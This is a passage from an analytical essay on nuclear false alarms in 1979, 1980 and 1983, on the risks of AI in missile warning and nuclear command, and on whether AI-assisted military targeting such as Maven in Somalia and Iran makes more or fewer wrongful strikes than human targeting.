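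According to the National Security Archive, the false data came from test software that was already running on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the Air Force then built a separate test center for $16 million so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system. This closed the route the false data had taken, even though nobody fully understood the fault.

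### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that ten minutes after this order, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles. It then showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly landed already.

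The fault was in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for sending. NORAD tested its lines by constantly transmitting messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip that cost 46 cents failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff had no display of the messages going to everyone else.

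Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the officers doubted the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. The fault came back on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Part of the problem was the human procedure, under which SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After June, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a screen showing what it was sending.

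Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war, because trained people had recognised the error before anyone did anything irreversible. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since American officers may never have come close to launching, but Soviet officers who detected the bombers' preparations could have become alarmed. Brown told Carter that the incidents further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

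One of these alarms may have nearly reached the president. In a second-hand account by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning by his military assistant, who reported 250 Soviet missiles and then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June much better, as does the figure of 2,200, which looks like a product of the faulty chip. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, so his account may combine the two alarms.

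### The Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations between the two countries were very tense. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the satellite command center that night.

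This time the sensor was wrong. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a missile launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. According to Podvig, Petrov took less than five minutes to check for visual confirmation of the launches, conclude that the alarm was false, and report this to a higher command center. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with The Washington Post, describes the decision as largely a guess, though he knew that the system had flaws and thought that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

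Petrov's judgement removed a serious danger, but we can't know that nuclear war would have followed without it, even though he is popularly credited with preventing one alone. He had no quick way to prove the alarm false, and a report of a real attack could have started the sequence leading to retaliation. But an automatic alert had already reached the General Staff, so his superiors would not have depended on him to learn of the alarm. Soviet leaders would also have had to agree on a response, and under the procedures Podvig describes they would normally have waited for explosions. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, adds that the Soviet system was built to detect a massive attack, and that the military was confident enough of its surviving forces to ride out a small one.

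The evidence is also weaker than for the American alarms. Podvig warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians rely mostly on interviews and memoirs.

### Why independent sensors matter

A second sensor can expose a false alarm if it doesn't share the first one's fault. American designers used satellites and radars partly because the two detect different things. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket's flame to an infrared satellite, but it doesn't produce a missile track on radar.

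Even another radar can help if it is in a different place. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast reported a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes being on the emergency call at 4 a.m., hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Despite the high confidence in its report, the radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

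Checking a warning against a second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite system and a radar network each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm at the same time only once in a million checks (1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same program, and that once in 10,000 checks this program makes both appear to report an attack. That adds about 100 joint false alarms per million checks, making them roughly 100 times as likely. With one check a minute, officers would see both sensors falsely report an attack about once a week, instead of once in nearly two years. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would hardly help, because the shared program would still cause about 100 joint false alarms per million checks.

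The 1979 and 1980 alarms both came from faults in shared computers, and officers recognised them as false because some sensor data bypassed those computers. If every screen had depended on the faulty equipment, officers at several command posts could have wrongly agreed that an attack was under way.

Independent confirmation takes time, however. If a country's satellites detect a launch 28 minutes before impact, and it waits for radar to confirm the attack 15 minutes before impact, it has used almost half its warning time. Requiring both sensors to agree also increases the chance of missing a real attack, since either one could fail or be destroyed.

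### What AI could add to warning

The strongest argument for using AI in warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide how to respond. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that software could "buy back time" by recognising a launch faster. Leaders would then be under less pressure to act on a false warning. Algorithms also don't get tired, and might detect a pattern that a watch officer misses at the end of a night shift.

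AI can save time only by speeding up the analysis of a warning, because the missile's flight time is fixed. In 1979, that analysis took nearly six minutes, a large share of the time a president might have. But a simple program could have caught the main contradiction by comparing the number of missiles on NORAD's display with the number the sensors had detected. AI would be more useful for ambiguous signals, such as the heat sources that satellites must distinguish from real launches every day.

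Engineers have plenty of real data for that narrower task, because satellites have recorded many test launches, space launches and natural sources of heat. They can train a model to distinguish these and test it on new examples. A model trained on thousands of recordings of sunlit clouds might have classified the 1983 signal as a false alarm.

### What AI could break

There is no real-world training data for a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever launched one. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train a detection model on simulations, which increases the risk of an unnoticed flaw. James Johnson, writing for CSIS, makes a similar point about predicting an adversary's behaviour in a nuclear crisis. A model that is excellent at recognising one rocket may still have no reliable basis for judging whether 40 rockets are an exercise or the start of a war.

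The false data behind the 1979 alarm was a simulated Soviet attack. A model trained on simulated Soviet attacks might have rated it a near-perfect match, with very high confidence. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm will be false, even if the detector is very accurate.

AI could also make sensors less independent. An obvious use is to combine satellite, radar and other data into a single assessment that a leader could read more easily. But if that assessment replaces the separate feeds, the model becomes the shared program in the calculation above. Giving each sensor its own model would not make them fully independent if engineers trained the models on the same simulations. A safer design would keep the original feeds on separate screens, as they were in 1979.

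Horowitz also warns that an enemy could hack or deceive the model, and that a country that trusted it completely might reduce or remove its watch officers. Even if the officers stayed, automation bias could make an officer in Petrov's position less willing to call an alarm false. Algorithm aversion could instead lead an officer to ignore reliable software when it correctly identifies a false alarm, which Horowitz calls a "trust gap".

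Leaders might also rely more on a better warning system. In 2001, a fire at a control center left Russia without any satellite warning for almost four months. Podvig argued in 2003 that the decline of the Russian system did not make an accidental launch much more likely, because the military had never depended on it and knew how poor it had become. If AI made the system seem reliable enough for launch on warning, a rare false alarm could do more harm than frequent ones that leaders have learned to doubt.

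### Would leaders let a machine decide?

Singer thinks they would not, mainly for political reasons. An elected leader who proposed giving the decision to AI would face a public outcry. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Armed forces also have little need for AI here. They want it to find moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

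The most serious potential counterexample is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which could send launch orders by rocket directly to missile silos if an attack had destroyed normal communications. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed having it issue the order automatically under certain conditions. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Perimeter therefore mostly supports Singer, but it also shows that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike will at least consider automation.

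That fear is central to Horowitz's argument. If a country is confident in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, it can wait and has little reason to take risks with AI. A country that doubts this ability may want faster warning or automatic retaliation. Horowitz expects these options to tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than the United States.

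AI could weaken that confidence without being part of any nuclear system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that software able to track submarines and mobile missile launchers could make the country that owns them fear losing them, giving it a reason to strike first. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be easy. Mobile launchers can move before a weapon arrives, and monitoring the ocean would take an enormous number of sensors, as well as better batteries and communications. But a government might act on the fear even if its submarines were still safe.

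Singer sees the danger in how AI affects human decisions, and argues that it could make war more likely. One risk is an arms race in which governments believe that falling behind would be permanent. Another is miscalculation, because AI can produce convincing false images and mistaken analysis, and a rival's AI is harder to assess than the number of ships it has. Leaders before the First World War wrongly believed that new technology favoured whoever attacked first, and Singer sees a similar belief about AI today.

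The third is shorter decision time. Singer's main example is the hypersonic glide weapon, which manoeuvres around sensors and defences and could cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes. He says these weapons depend on AI-enabled guidance. The effect on warning may be smaller than he suggests, because infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the weapon. Much of the lost time would come from radar detecting the weapon later. That would still be a serious loss, since radar provides the independent check.

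Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once headed the Pentagon's AI center, is more worried about what leaders see before they decide. In September 2025 he found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also influence nuclear decisions. For example, a recognition model in Maven could mislabel a convoy, and a language model summarising the report could then describe the convoy as preparing for a missile launch. A president reading the summary might not know that AI had helped produce it.

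Leaders have always depended on other people and machines to tell them whether an attack is under way. Odom wrote after the October 1979 alarm that he could have put the president on the line instantly, with "only the uncertain data" to go on. A model that summarized such data as if it were certain could influence the decision to launch, even though Singer may well be right that no leader would let a machine order a launch. Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would at least let a leader ask what the original sensors showed.

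### Rules on human control of launch

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known international commitment on the issue, but it isn't binding and has no means of verification. In 2025 Shanahan thought it remained to be seen whether current or future governments would follow through. In June 2026 Singer still listed the agreement among the barriers to autonomous launch, but he thought the two leaders had agreed easily because neither would have considered handing the decision to AI.

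US law also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Singer counts this as a real barrier but notes that governments can change or ignore laws. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend that promise beyond the launch itself to warning and intelligence.

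Agreements among more countries are weaker. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the United States voted against it, and resolutions of this kind do not bind states. France, Britain and the United States had promised in a 2022 UN working paper to maintain human control over nuclear decisions, but the paper did not mention AI. According to Shanahan, a draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI contained a similar promise, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

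Most of these commitments concern who gives the order, the part governments were least likely to automate. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning as a next step, since the United States and China both want to avoid an accidental war. Singer would rather limit hypersonic weapons and other systems that shorten the time to decide. Limits on missiles would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but could hardly tell from outside whether an officer at a warning center still checks the sensors himself.

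## Whether AI-assisted decisions err more than human ones

False nuclear alarms are so rare that researchers study them one at a time. Conventional air strikes number in the thousands, so in principle someone could compare the error rates of forces that use AI with those of forces that don't. Without that comparison, the fact that humans also make mistakes is not yet an argument for military AI. The public evidence is far from enough to make the comparison, but it does show how people make mistakes without AI and how many more targets they can strike with it.

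### Three strikes that people got wrong

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a House committee that July. His staff had the street address of the headquarters but not its coordinates, so an officer estimated the position from street numbers on parallel streets. Tenet said this method was inappropriate for aiming bombs. Reviewers then checked the building against databases of places to avoid, but these still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer questioned whether the building was the headquarters, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that it was an accident.

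On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. According to the military's inquiry, the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and its electronic messaging equipment then failed. The target's coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description and chose the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

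The 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. US forces were expecting an attack on the airport by someone in a white Toyota Corolla. They followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for an existing belief. His review found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch, though he thought someone watching live could easily have missed it.

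Software could have helped in some of these cases. Even a simple program could have compared the Kunduz coordinates with the no-strike list in a fraction of a second. A recognition model might have detected the child in Kabul. But an automatic check against the databases would have approved the Belgrade strike, just as the human reviewers did, because the databases were wrong.

Confirmation bias is also common outside Kabul. The journalist Azmat Khan, who obtained more than 1,300 US military records on alleged civilian casualties, told Democracy Now! (2021) that this bias was the main reason the military mistook civilians for combatants.

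None of this gives us a human error rate. Official inquiries concentrate on strikes that attracted attention, and they don't count the comparable strikes that hit the right building. The New York Times reported that the military counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but the newspaper's reporters found hundreds of deaths there and in Afghanistan that the military hadn't counted. The campaign against Islamic State also involved some AI, since Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Maven was in Afghanistan by 2018, so even the Kabul strike may not be a purely human case, although the inspector general's public findings blamed people.

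### Error rate and total errors

Even a reliable human error rate would leave part of the comparison undone, because the number of strikes matters too. The number of wrongful strikes depends on three quantities:

wrongful strikes = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

The table applies this formula to two imaginary forces.

| | Without AI | With AI |
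|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations a day | 2.5 | 20 |
| Share of wrong ones that reviewers miss | 10% | 20% |
| Wrongful strikes a day | 0.25 | 4 |
| Wrongful strikes per recommendation | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The force with AI has a lower error rate, even though its hurried reviewers miss twice as large a share of the errors. But it hits sixteen times as many wrong targets each day. AI has therefore made this force both more accurate and more dangerous to civilians.

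Which of them has the better argument depends on how the force uses the extra speed. Suppose that two forces each review the same list of 10,000 proposed targets and stop at the end of it. The force without AI takes 200 days and makes 50 wrongful strikes, while the force with AI takes 10 days and makes 40, so its lower error rate spares civilians. But if both forces fight for 10 days and review as many targets as they can, the force without AI makes 2.5 wrongful strikes on average and the force with AI still makes 40. At these error rates, the force with AI would have to review fewer than about 63 targets a day to make fewer wrongful strikes per day than the force without it.

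Commanders would say that extra strikes also have benefits, such as destroying missiles before the enemy can fire them or ending a war sooner. These benefits could outweigh the additional mistakes, but that claim needs evidence beyond a lower error rate.

### How many people and how many strikes

Maven's best-known efficiency figure, 20 people in place of 2,000, compares targeting work in 2022 with that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain in *Beyond Targeting* (2026). The 18th Airborne Corps needed time to reach that efficiency, and its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, "did not go especially well".

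The hundredfold difference is in labour and does not measure mistakes. The two teams also worked in different wars, nineteen years apart, so some of the saving may come from better communications and other ordinary software. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. An armed force can use the saving to handle the same number of targets with fewer people, or far more targets with the same number of people.

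The war in Iran suggests that the United States mostly chose more targets. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, US Central Command said its forces hit 1,000 targets on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April 2026, an average of about 330 a day over 39 days. With 13,000 targets, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of wrongful strikes means 13 more wrong targets.

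Researchers disagree about how unusual this pace was. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the first day's total "unachievable by humans alone" and says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. Just Security says more cautiously that the scale and tempo were perhaps higher than in any US operation since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 campaign may therefore have been as intense, with thousands of people doing the work that software does now. If so, AI mainly reduced the staff needed to sustain a fast campaign, which could still lead to more strikes over time.

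Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The evidence is thin, because Hudson cites a Reuters article dated 20 March, more than two weeks before the campaign ended, so the 13,500 figure probably came from somewhere else. "Supported" could also mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map. But if the claim is roughly right, there were almost no US strikes without Maven to compare with the rest.

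The death toll also doesn't help much in comparing AI-assisted decisions with human ones. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April, but these combine American and Israeli strikes and don't separate attacks on the wrong target from civilian deaths near a real target.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

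The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after, using records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The first two rows of the table are counts from the investigation, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is one count divided by the other.

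| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The growth in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

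The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weak. About 9 of the earlier strikes and a little over 30 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians. With numbers this small, the gap could easily arise by chance. The death counts are even less stable, because one strike on a crowded house can change them greatly.

The growth in strikes is much clearer, but looser rules for attacks could also explain it. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that US forces previously had to judge that a suspected member of the armed group al-Shabaab threatened the United States before attacking. Under the new directive they could kill anyone they believed to be a member. Shabibi also notes that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and that the military used private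 contractors more.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept also reported that the military loosened the old requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. But Truthout's *US Counter Terror Air Strikes Double in Trump's First Year* reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep that requirement. If he did, the new rules are a better explanation for more strikes than for more deaths per strike.

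The dates also make the comparison less clear. The new rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their effects. Maven's arrival is a poor measure of how much people used it, since special operators there reportedly disconnected it at first.

Common Dreams gives Airwars' minimum count for Somalia since 2007 as 92 civilians, but the two periods in the table add up to 104. Airwars may have revised its records, or the two totals may include different strikes.

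Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, which is a fair reply to people who promised those improvements, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. According to the investigation, establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its published reply contains no figures.

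### The case that AI reduces harm

A program can watch every part of a video for hours without tiring and compare each proposed target with every known hospital. These abilities address failures that killed people in Kunduz and Kabul, so some people who work to protect civilians welcome AI. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties". She also thinks that people should remain accountable.

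Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He notes that a single accident led Uber to close its self-driving programme, and he expects people to react more strongly to deaths from automated weapons than to deaths from human error, even if the weapons are safer overall. He may well be right about the reaction, but the comparison holds only if AI-assisted targeting makes fewer deadly errors than human targeting, which nobody has yet shown. Companies can work out a crash rate for their cars because they know how many miles the cars drive and crashes are hard to overlook. Nobody outside the military knows how many targets its software has proposed, and a wrongful strike can be mistaken for a success for years. Albergotti allows that automation could "in the grimmest case make deadly errors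 at scale".

How much AI protects civilians will depend on what armed forces ask it to do. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised targeting systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets, rather than to limit civilian harm. A program also can't protect a power line or an aid group's office that is missing from its records, and according to Just Security, governments have neglected data on such sites while spending heavily on intelligence about their enemies. Both problems have solutions, since an army with the money for software that detects missile launchers can also fund software that detects playgrounds.

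O'Connor reported that Larry Lewis is most worried that nobody will check the results after a strike. Lewis worked with the US military on the first analytical studies of how to reduce civilian harm, according to CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*. The Belgrade case fits his view, because the databases were wrong for about three years and the people who maintained them learned of the mistake only when bombs hit the embassy. A force that examines its strikes can find a wrong record, correct it and remove it from every later target list. Without such checks, the errors of even a very accurate system go uncorrected, and its operators cannot know how accurate it is.

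Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help a small team sort reports, but it can't visit a bomb site, and officials would also have to check its conclusions.

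Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could reduce or increase civilian harm, depending mostly on how well leaders introduce and supervise the systems. That seems right, and it makes the staff cuts more worrying than any particular software flaw.

### Faults that many decisions share

Two forces with the same average number of errors can face very different risks. Suppose people make 1,000 targeting decisions separately, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, 10 will be wrong, and about 19 times out of 20 the total will be between 4 and 16.

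Now suppose that software supports all 1,000 decisions and has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes 100 of them wrong. The average is again 10 errors, but there is a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 100. An army that used a new version in each of three campaigns would have a 73% chance of seeing no errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With such a good record, its commanders would probably be reducing the number of reviewers by the time a fault occurred.

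Mistakes are also easier to notice when analysts don't all make the same ones. If one analyst in ten mistakes a certain type of clinic for a barracks, the other nine may object, but they probably won't if all ten rely on one model that makes this mistake.

Running several programs in sequence can make errors more likely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes AI targeting systems as different types of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws. If four programs are each right 95% of the time, the final result is right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), assuming their mistakes are unrelated and no program corrects an earlier one's mistake. Later programs can sometimes catch a mistake, but only if engineers design them to look for it.

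People can share faults too, so the contrast with software has limits. Everyone who reviewed the Belgrade target used databases with the same wrong address, and the US Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust their system. Software also has the advantage that one update can correct a fault everywhere once engineers find it, whereas an army has to retrain thousands of people one by one, and some of them will forget.

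But someone has to find the fault first, and a cluster of similar mistakes may be the earliest sign of it. Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) argues that one major incident can be a mistake, but that reports of several strikes on places where families gather raise the question of whether they share a cause. It suggests that the cause could be bad intelligence, poor targeting decisions or a greater willingness to put civilians at risk. A software fault could produce the same pattern, and investigators could tell these causes apart only if they had records of how each target got onto the target list.

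### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would need two groups that differ only in their use of AI. In Somalia, the rules of engagement changed at nearly the same time as the software. The US military could have avoided this problem by choosing at random which units received Maven first and comparing them with those still waiting. It could still do this with major updates, or with allied forces that are only now adopting such systems.

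A harder problem is that wrongful strikes are a small share of all strikes, so even a large campaign contains few of them. The two imaginary forces had error rates of 0.5% and 0.4% per recommendation. To tell these rates apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), researchers would need about 70,000 recommendations from each force. That is more than five times the number of targets that the United States struck in Iran. Even if AI cut the error rate in half, from 0.5% to 0.25%, they would need more than 9,000 from each.

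A staged test could be much smaller. Researchers could give teams with and without AI old target files with known answers, including some that led to disasters. Each team would see only the information available at the time. If unaided reviewers miss 10% of the bad targets and assisted reviewers miss 20%, about 200 bad targets for each group would usually be enough to show the difference. The test would measure how often reviewers miss errors, but not how many extra targets commanders would approve in a real war because the software made it easy.

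Comparing AI-assisted and human decisions in real wars would therefore require records that the military has so far lacked or kept secret. They should include the number of recommendations as well as strikes, what the software contributed to each one, how long a person spent checking it, and how often people rejected a recommendation. Central Command has said it did not know whether AI was involved in one set of strikes in Iraq. The records should also include civilian deaths from strikes on correctly identified targets, since a force could make fewer mistakes while accepting far more of those deaths.

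Comparing AI-assisted decisions with human ones would require someone other than the attacker to count the dead. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths from US action in Somalia since 2007, while the military had counted two. With a count that low, no change in software could have visibly reduced the military's figure. Outsiders now have even less official information. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in the country in 2026 by early December, and that in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.
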